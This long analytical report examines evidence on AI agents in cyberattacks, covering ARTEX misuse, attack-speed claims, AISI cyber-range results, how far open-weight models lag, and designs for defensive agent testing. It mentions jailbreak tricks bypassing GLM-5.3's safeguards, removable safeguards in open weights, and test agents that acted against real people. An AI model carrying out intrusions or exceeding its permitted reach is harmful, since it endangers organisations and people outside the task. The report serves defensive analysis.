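### A testing tool in attackers' hands

ARTEX is a set of six cooperating agents that began as a penetration-testing tool and works with many AI models. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published it in July 2026, and by early October attackers had used it against several South Korean banks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that attackers stole data from financial institutions in that campaign. Li withdrew the code on 8 October, but others had already copied it. In early November the FBI counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels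 reachable over the internet.

An agent that can test its owner's network can evidently attack someone else's, and attackers got ARTEX for free. Both criminals and spies have used it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used it against several high-value targets, and Microsoft has named Chinese and North Korean state groups among its users. Fabian had not expected this of careful, targeted groups, because he thought they would hesitate to trust important operations to unpredictable agents that might give them away.

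The timings for ARTEX cover very different amounts of work. Mandiant saw it perform 27 actions in 23 seconds while it checked permissions in a victim's cloud account. Techzine reports that Microsoft found one group using ARTEX had, in several cases, gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours. *Microsoft slaat alarm over ai-cyberaanvallen* (Monterie, 2026) covers Microsoft's warning, probably based on this finding, that organisations sometimes have only three hours to stop an attack on their cloud systems.

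### Commands per hour

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. In an interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), he described a group whose agent issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

These rates don't show how much time the agent saved unless we also know how many commands a person would have needed. At 50 commands an hour, a person would take 22 hours to issue 1,100, but an experienced intruder wouldn't issue that many. If 60 well-chosen commands were enough, the person would finish in 72 minutes, only 14 minutes behind the agent. The figure of 60 is hypothetical, and the true number could be much higher. Meyers himself says that agents mostly use known methods, faster and in greater volume.

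Counts of agent-run attacks have risen steeply too. Nicole quotes Meyers as saying that CrowdStrike tracked about 26 groups using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. By late October the company had recorded three times as many such intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first. In December Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks it tracks are "AI-assisted" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). That term can cover anything from a phishing email polished by a chatbot to an intrusion run by an agent. Analysts have also become better at recognising agents, which may explain some of the rise, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them. Still, the increase is large, and reports from Microsoft, Mandiant and Amazon make it hard to dismiss as one company's marketing.

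### The attack without AI

Investigators identified many of these agents because the attackers were careless. CrowdStrike could study its four campaigns because each attacker had left the agent's files in a folder open to the internet. DIVD relied on the notes in the scripts. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. If an attacker removed those traces, investigators could mistake the agent for a person and count its speed as evidence of how fast human attackers work.

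Even perfect records of intrusions would not show whether AI made attacks faster, because nobody attacks the same network twice under otherwise equal conditions, once with AI and once without. Attackers who adopt agents may also choose easier victims, or may already have been the fastest. The fastest human-run breakout took 27 seconds, less time than the Argentine agent needed to try a second approach.

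AI may also let attackers break into more organizations, which the duration of a single intrusion doesn't measure. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal millions of citizens' records, according to Gambit Security research described in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The campaign lasted weeks, so it did not run at machine speed. But if the same people could have breached only two or three agencies without AI, it made them far more dangerous even if no single break-in was faster.

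## Controlled tests of AI-run attacks

Researchers can build a practice network, called a cyber range, and attack it many times under the same conditions, which they can't do with records of real intrusions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has experts build its ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes each range as a simulated network whose weaknesses form a chain of attack steps. Because the builders know the chain, they can count how many steps an agent completed even if it never reached the end, and they can give later models the same test.

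AISI used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a single system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that such puzzles were too simple and showed little about how defenders' monitoring would affect an attack. They also don't test whether a model can continue an attack after exploiting the first flaw. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested attacking agents on 1,148 automatically built ranges. In 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs where an agent exploited the first flaw, it failed to complete the rest of the attack.

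Testers have to restore the test network after every run, because a model that starts with access left over from an earlier run will look faster than it is. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same systems.

### A 32-step company network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The security firm SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's ranges, according to the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the break-in. No defenders are present, and the test does not penalize the agent for actions that would set off an alarm.

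In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

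Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models completed more steps when they could use more tokens, so a step count is hard to interpret without the token budget. AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have got further with a larger budget.

A run with the full budget cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if the model doesn't stall at the same point every time. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from step counts alone whether a model stalled because it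 lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, although Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported AISI's figure as 2 of 10.

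Ten runs are too few to rank models that succeed in 2, 3 or even 6 of them. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The improvement in Mythos Preview is more convincing because the new version also completed the range that the old one had failed to finish.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports results for its hardest range so far, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found a way through in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

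Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this particular network. If the true success rate were 78%, a run of twelve would happen only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. It also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so users of the public version shouldn't expect the same results. Dividing AISI's 20-hour estimate for the older range by these five hours would not give a valid speed-up, because the two figures are for different networks.

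The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised AISI on its newer ranges. The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), at the same time as the results. It wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

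Other tests show a smaller jump between the same generations of models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a set of end-to-end attack scenarios, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level. A test on a single network can make progress look more abrupt than it is, because a model that can't get past one obstacle scores zero and a slightly better one may score 100%. Irregular's averages over many tasks are probably a better guide to the size of the improvement.

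It is less clear how much a working defence would change the results. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares the same attacking agent in a static network and in one where AI defenders act against it. The defenders cut the attacker's success rate by 0 to 55%, depending on the conditions. AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges. It has also had to make its tests safer. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most testing around 1 October.

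### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined the two claims separately, using all the public evidence it could find, and reached a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model can build exploits. The leading models' scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The benchmarks include AISI's puzzles and ranges, so the index partly repeats AISI's findings.

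Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

The main evidence on finding flaws was a surge in reports. In 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If companies spend several times as much on looking for flaws, they may find several times as many even with an older model.

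The maintainers of the software library curl had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may instead come from checking whether suspected flaws are real. A model that is good at writing exploits can do this, so people waste less time on false reports.

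Testing several models on the same flaw and recording what each one costs can separate skill from spending. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports such a test on a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding the flaw, while a newer one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. This suggests finding flaws has become much cheaper since Epoch AI's review, though the test covers only one flaw and Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws. It also compares newer AI with older AI, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves a human expert.

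### One success in ten

Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to get through a network, and an agent can do it in one hour but succeeds in only one run out of ten. The agent is 20 times faster if only the successful run is counted. But an attacker who starts again after each failure will need ten runs on average. If failed runs also last an hour, the attack takes ten hours on average, and the agent is twice as fast as the expert. If failed runs last four hours because the agent keeps trying until its budget is gone, the average is 37 hours and the expert is faster.

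The attacker could also start ten copies of the agent at once. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy succeeds within the hour is 65%. Or the attacker could send one agent against each of 100 similar companies and expect to get into about ten. Unreliable agents are therefore more useful to a gang that will accept any victim than to a spy with a particular target.

An agent can fail any number of times in a test range without defenders, but on a defended network each failure risks detection. If each failed run has a one-in-five chance of alerting the security staff, who then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever getting through drops to 36%.

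Some benchmarks' scoring hides these differences. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counts one of its internal cyber ranges as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would pass 81% of the time. This scoring is a reasonable way to find out whether an attack is possible at all, but it gives little information about how long an attacker would need.

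### The 25-minute ransomware attack

One of the largest claimed reductions in attack time comes from Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (May 2025), the team reported that it had simulated a ransomware attack, using AI at every stage, and had gone from the first compromise to the theft of data in 25 minutes. It called this a "100x increase in speed".

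Unit 42 set and timed the task itself. In its account, it does not describe the target network or its defences, or state the number of attempts. It says the agents in its framework need "minimal input from the attacker", but does not say what its staff did during those 25 minutes.

The article also gives no baseline for "100x". The most likely one is the average time from break-in to data theft in real cases, which the article puts at nine days in 2021 and two days in 2024. Two days is about 115 times as long as the simulation's 25 minutes, and nine days is about 518 times as long. But in one in five real cases, according to the article, the theft took less than an hour. The simulation was less than 2.4 times as fast as those cases.

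Real intruders also spend time on things a simulation can leave out. They may wait for the weekend, sell the access to another gang or move slowly to avoid detection. Some of them presumably used AI as well, so the real average doesn't measure attacks without AI.

The factor of 100 is older than the simulation. Palo Alto Networks' *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (2025) traces it to a November 2024 prediction that some incidents in 2025 could take under 30 minutes. The article, published in September 2025, also states that some attacks achieve their objectives in as little as 25 minutes. By January 2026, the announcement of Palo Alto Networks' *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026) read "Ransomware attacks now complete in as little as 25 minutes", with no mention of a simulation. The simulation isn't evidence that real attacks are that fast, though some may well be, since CrowdStrike has recorded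 data theft within five minutes of an account takeover.

Unit 42 has since staged an even faster attack. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* summarises a test in which three cooperating agents, after a single instruction from a person, went from initial access to stolen data in a Google cloud environment within two to three minutes. That speed matters to security teams, but to tell how much of it comes from AI, one would also need to know how long an expert using ordinary scripts would take in the same environment.

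Estimates of human time can be very rough even for a real attack. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents did work that would normally take human operators around two weeks. CyberScoop quotes a Unit 42 executive as saying that the attacker, in what appears to be the same case, needed less than 10 hours for what would once have taken at least 10 days. The attack was 24 times faster if that means ten days of round-the-clock work, but only eight times faster if it means ten eight-hour working days. Two weeks contain ten working days, so the two estimates may be the same.

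Another of the company's claims mixes effort with elapsed time. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks credited frontier models with "a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in under three weeks. A year is about 17 times as long as three weeks, but this doesn't mean that any single attack would run 17 times faster. Many copies of a model can work at the same time, just as twenty testers could share a year of one tester's effort and finish in under three weeks. The shorter calendar time is still a real benefit for a defender with a deadline.

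### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would time two groups, one with AI and one without, as they attack identical copies of a network with the same goal and the same defenders. Each person should take part only once, because anyone who has already attacked the network knows the way through. The group without AI should keep its usual scanners and scripts, because otherwise time saved by ordinary automation would look like time saved by AI. The AI group's total should include any hours people spend setting up the agents or helping them when they get stuck.

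The organisers also have to decide how to count unfinished runs, because leaving them out makes the agents look faster and more reliable than they were. Suppose three of five AI runs succeed after one, three and five hours, and the other two are still going when the test ends after 24 hours. The successful runs average three hours, but the median of all five is five hours, and only 60% succeeded.

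The table scores the main results on these points.

| Result | Compared with | Same task and target? | Same defence? | Failed runs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 32-step network | Estimated 20 hours for an expert | Yes, by estimate | Yes, no defenders | Yes |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Older AI model | Yes | Yes, no security team | Yes |
| Irregular, attack scenarios | Older AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
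| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Same agent without defenders | Yes | No, varied on purpose | Yes |
| Xint, browser flaw | Older AI models | Yes | Not applicable | In part |
| Unit 42, 25-minute simulation | Apparently, average real intrusions | No | No | Not stated |
| Unit 42, real ransomware case | Estimated human time | Yes, by estimate | Yes, by estimate | No, one successful attack |

AISI repeated its tests and reported failed runs, and the results are good evidence that models can now carry out long attacks they couldn't complete a year earlier. They are weaker evidence that AI saves time, because AISI plots progress on the 32-step network against tokens used, not hours, and its figure of 20 hours for a human expert is an estimate. A trial that put professional testers and AI agents on the same university network came closer to a direct comparison.

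AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter, single-skill tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls below a given level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

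The 16 minutes are the expert's time, and the model might need two minutes or two hours for the same task. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months therefore doesn't mean that attacks become twice as fast over that period. It means that a model can complete more of an attack without help. That can shorten an attack considerably if the attacker would otherwise have had to wait for a skilled person, even when the model works no faster than that person would.

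## The argument for testing defences continuously, and its critics

Within two weeks in August 2026, three texts urged organisations to turn AI agents on their own systems before attackers did. Fabian's came out on 13 August. Brockman's followed on 17 August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, on 27 August. More than 100 companies signed the letter, including Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Put together, the texts make this argument:

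1. Attackers will soon have AI that can carry out much of an attack.
2. Such attacks move faster than people can respond.
3. Defenders know their own systems and get the strongest models before most attackers do.
4. Defenders should therefore use this head start, the "defender's window", to find and fix their weaknesses now.

On its own, this argument supports only one large clean-up. The case for continuous testing also assumes that new weaknesses keep appearing. That seems safe to assume, since staff install software and change settings all the time, and a newer model may find flaws that an older one missed in unchanged code.

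People respond slowly, as the Dutch institute DIVD's 28-hour response showed. Testing defences more often doesn't make them respond faster, but it removes weaknesses beforehand, so fewer attacks need a response.

The three texts make different recommendations. Brockman wants agents to find weaknesses and help repair them. His main evidence is an incident in which AI agents used previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords to break into OpenAI's research systems and then into those of the company Hugging Face. He admits that OpenAI had underestimated its own models. Fabian mainly wants agents that test detection and response. The letter's signatories assign continuous testing only to security companies and their technology partners, and ask every other organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work. Axios points out that the signatories did not commit to any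 deadlines or investments.

Fabian stresses defenders' "home-field knowledge", but he also writes that attackers' agents can read a network's documentation and learn their way around quickly, so the advantage lasts only if defenders use it first. Brockman is more hopeful about the long run. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders permanently, because models can learn to write much safer code and help prove mathematically that software is secure.

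### How far attackers are behind

The length of the window depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their makers can't monitor or withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards. Fabian expected open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of August's best models within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027.

In July, AISI had put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based this estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

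Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released that month, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well short of the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the company network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit. It never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was nevertheless the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models had first done so only a few months earlier.

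Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the company's own tests of exploit-building. Z.ai let selected security partners examine the model for two weeks before releasing the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

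Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside estimate is consistent with their findings. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result on 23 October, which would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best closed models of March or April. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match the best closed models of August in February or March 2027, at the early end of Fabian's range.

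To limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practised before releasing the weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

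So the removal reduced the model's 57-point gain by less than 10 points, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter on a defended network. But an attacker who wants a lower failure rate can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

The lag may be much shorter in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that covers many kinds of task. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier, at the start of September. By that measure, open-weight models passed the August frontier within three months of Fabian's forecast. It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro also passed that frontier in hacking, and Moonshot itself places it behind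 the best closed models.

A defender with early access to a strong model has about as long as the lag to find and repair the flaws that attackers will later find with an equally strong open model. Verizon reported a median of 43 days for a full repair. A six-month lag would therefore leave more than four months to search for flaws, while a 64-day lag would leave three weeks.

Not every defender gets a head start, though. Brockman writes that OpenAI releases its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. A hospital outside such a programme may have to wait for an open-weight model, which its attackers can download on the same day. The letter's signatories want governments to speed up the expansion of these programmes, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. Some attackers already use closed models, including the groups that used Claude Code to attack Mexican agencies and Argentine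 healthcare organisations.

### The disaster that hasn't come

If capable open-weight models are already available, one might expect to see damage from them. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model people had feared, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes him as an example of exaggeration.

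Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a wave that people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software and doubts that "fine" is the right word for it. He also notes that an exploit is only one step of an attack. An attacker with a working browser exploit still has to set up a malicious site and get victims to visit it.

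His argument is a good answer to predictions of sudden collapse but a weaker one to the case for testing now, because a company can suffer a serious break-in without any wider disaster. A month or two is also a short time to judge by, given how late many attacks come.

### Weekly, daily or yearly

Suppose a weakness appears in a company's network at a random time, the next test always finds it, and repair then takes 43 days. If tests are *T* days apart, the weakness goes undetected for *T*/2 days on average, so the average exposure is *T*/2 + 43 days.

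| Testing | Average wait for a test | Average total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182.5 days | 225.5 days |
| Monthly | 15 days | 58 days |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 46.5 days |
| Daily | 0.5 days | 43.5 days |

Going from yearly to weekly testing shortens exposure by 179 days, and going from weekly to daily shortens it by only three more. A company that already tests weekly would gain more by cutting its repair time by a week than by testing daily. The three days saved also come at the end of the exposure, so an attacker who finds the weakness on its second day gets in under either schedule.

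The result depends on the repair time. If the company could repair everything in a day, the average exposure would be 4.5 days with weekly testing and 1.5 with daily testing, so daily testing would cut it by two-thirds. Continuous testing is therefore most useful to organisations that already repair quickly. The 43-day figure is a median for completed repairs, so some weaknesses take much longer, and companies may deal with the most urgent ones sooner.

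Real tests miss things, which strengthens the case for frequent testing. If each test has an independent one-in-five chance of finding a weakness, the average wait is 4.5 times the interval between tests. That is 31.5 days for weekly testing and 4.5 for daily testing, so daily testing saves 27 days, compared with three if tests never missed. But this holds only if the misses are random. If an agent can't detect a certain kind of weakness, running it every day won't help.

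The example also assumes that repair time doesn't depend on how many weaknesses the tests find. If a team can repair ten weaknesses a week and a new agent finds twelve, the backlog grows by 104 in a year, and a weakness found at the end of that year won't be repaired for more than ten weeks. Something like this may already be happening, since repair slowed in Verizon's data as the number of flaws to fix rose.

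Brockman calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings that people then have to check, and he wants agents to sort through the existing backlog and draft fixes. On his personal website, the AI took about an hour to fix the 13 issues it had found, and it moved the whole site to a different host in that time. A company would take longer, because customers depend on its service and colleagues must approve the change. He also recommends that agents review new code before it goes into use. This may be his best suggestion, because a weakness caught at that stage is never exposed to attackers.

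A company cannot shorten some delays by testing its own defences. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a controlled test of the period between a software maker publishing a fix and sending it to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a company that tested its computers every day could not have installed the updates during that period, because the maker had not yet sent them out. Only the maker can shorten the period, by sending out fixes sooner after publishing them.

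### Machines that can't stop for a patch

John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo objects that repair in industrial systems is slow. A water plant can't restart its pump controllers whenever a patch comes out. If it can shut down for maintenance only twice a year, a newly found weakness goes unrepaired for three months on average. Daily testing would barely shorten that delay, and a careless test could stop the pumps.

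The letter's signatories anticipate part of this objection. Where an organisation can't patch a system without disrupting an essential service, they recommend "compensating controls", meaning other protections that make the weakness harder to reach. The plant could, for example, cut the controllers off from the office network and let only a few people log in to them. An agent could then check whether any route from the office network to the controllers remains. Such a test may be well worth running even though the weakness stays in place for months.

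Leaving these systems alone has also become riskier. Attackers used to need a lot of time to learn how the machinery in a water or power plant works, and Axios reports that AI has drastically reduced the effort. It mentions an attack on US water systems that apparently used an AI-generated script.

### Passwords before agents

Critics can reasonably argue that companies would do more good by spending the money for new agents on basic security, such as fixing logins that require only a weak password, a problem they can find without an agent. Verizon's data partly support this argument, since most of the flaws under constant attack had patches that had been available for a long time.

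None of the three texts disputes the importance of basic security measures. Fabian expects malicious agents to be especially good at exploiting weak passwords, credentials left on disks and accounts with too many privileges. One of the four parts of OpenAI's defence plan is "fundamentals", such as limiting access and separating networks. So the disagreement is mostly about what to do first, and a company with many known, unfixed problems should probably start by fixing them.

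Agents are more useful for finding problems nobody knows about, such as settings that are dangerous only in combination. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, SpecterOps' co-founder, Frank (2026), suggests that company boards count how many dangerous paths to their most important systems the company has eliminated. This is a better measure than the number of findings because it goes up only when someone fixes something.

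But agents also give attackers new openings. Frank writes that they add accounts, permissions and connections to a network, and Fabian warns that anything a company sets up to help its own agents work efficiently will help an attacker's agent just as much.

### Selling the problem and the cure

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that attackers have used, and also sell models and services for defence. Brockman recommends OpenAI's Codex, though he says competitors' tools are worth considering too. Other signatories also have an interest. SpecterOps belongs to OpenAI's partner programme for cyber defence, and the security company Sophos takes part in both that programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Peterson's post *A call for collective action on cyber defense* explains why Sophos signed the letter and also promotes its product Sophos Fusion.

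The blog flyingpenguin criticises the letter for citing no data on losses. It also lists organisations that could measure whether attacks are becoming "far more widespread", and finds that none of them signed. They include GreyNoise and Shadowserver, which observe activity across the whole internet. Among insurers, which hold records of losses, Zurich signed but Munich Re and Lloyd's did not.

A missing signature is weak evidence, since an organisation may not have heard of the letter or may avoid signing letters on principle. The lack of loss data is a fairer criticism. AISI and CAISI have no security products to sell, and their tests support the claim that attackers are getting capable AI. But those tests measure what models can do, not how much harm attackers cause with them. The most detailed counts of real attacks by AI agents come from companies that sell security products, such as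 CrowdStrike.

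## How attacking agents work inside a company's defences

OpenAI and Google have each published a design for AI agents that attack the organisation running them. OpenAI's Defense Factory finds and repairs weaknesses, while Google's red-team agent would test how well the organisation detects and responds to attacks.

Much of the Defense Factory already exists. According to OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, it grew out of an emergency drive to secure the company's own systems, and OpenAI is still working towards a version that runs continuously. In November 2026 the company also introduced two products based on the same ideas. Daybreak Defense Factory, now in preview, investigates reported flaws and drafts patches, while Daybreak Red Team, in early access, looks for ways to attack a customer's web applications (Pogorelec, *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability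 fixes*, 2026). Google's design is only a proposal, which Fabian recommends to other red teams without claiming that Google runs a complete version.

### Five stages and one account

The Defense Factory repeats five stages: inventory, discovery, dynamic validation, ownership assignment and verified remediation. Agents keep notes on each system in a shared file that they read and add to at every stage, so they can focus the next round on changes and unsolved problems.

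In an invented example, a furniture retailer has a program that compiles a weekly sales report. The program's account should only be able to read sales figures, but years ago someone also gave it permission to edit customer records. This has caused no harm so far, but an intruder who took over the account could change delivery addresses.

The inventory stage starts from records of the company's cloud systems, its source code and deployment settings, and its lists of who runs each system. An agent reconciles these records, which often conflict, links each exposed system to its code and owner, and notes where it could not make a link. At the retailer, the list shows the report program, its account and the engineer responsible, Marta. The company decides how often the agent refreshes the list and whether the agent may write to it. OpenAI's agents helped build OpenAI's own inventory, but OpenAI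 labels the reusable instructions for this stage as proposed.

In the discovery stage, agents use the inventory, the source code, a security policy and a threat model, which describes what the company wants to protect and from whom. They scan the code for routes an attacker could take and add what they find to a pool of candidate weaknesses. Reports from ordinary scanners go straight into the same pool. People influence this stage in advance through the policy and threat model, which determine what the agents examine, and OpenAI describes no separate approval for each candidate. Customers of the Daybreak product can have agents check every new change to the code or repeat a full scan on a schedule. At the retailer, an agent compares what the report program does with what its account is allowed to do, and flags the mismatch.

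Access to a company's source code gives its attacking agents an advantage over most outsiders. However, *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found that the makers of 12 popular open-source attacking agents intended them mainly for testing a system from outside, without its code.

Dynamic validation takes the candidate weaknesses and whatever is needed to run the application. The agent first reads the code to judge how exposed a weakness is, then tries to reproduce it in an isolated copy of the system. OpenAI counts a weakness as validated only if the agent has reproduced it and kept the evidence. The agent also searches for duplicates, and it needs approval before it creates an entry in the company's issue tracker. In the retailer's case, the agent fills a copy of the system with made-up customers, logs in as the report program and changes an address.

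OpenAI had more trouble ranking the findings. The agents' first severity labels were too broad and varied with the instructions they received. Staff wrote down which priorities human reviewers expected and why, then repeatedly tested the agents against them. They also stopped sending findings to other teams until the agents got better at spotting duplicates, because several teams might otherwise have received the same problem under different names.

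To assign a validated weakness to an owner, an agent uses ownership records, workplace messages and the issue tracker, then creates an issue that names the owner and includes the evidence. The retailer's records still name Marta, who left in the spring, but recent messages suggest that the finance team now runs the report. OpenAI leaves ambiguous cases like this to people, so a security engineer asks the finance team, which confirms it. OpenAI adds that "assignment is not acknowledgment", since a team can own an issue for weeks without reading it.

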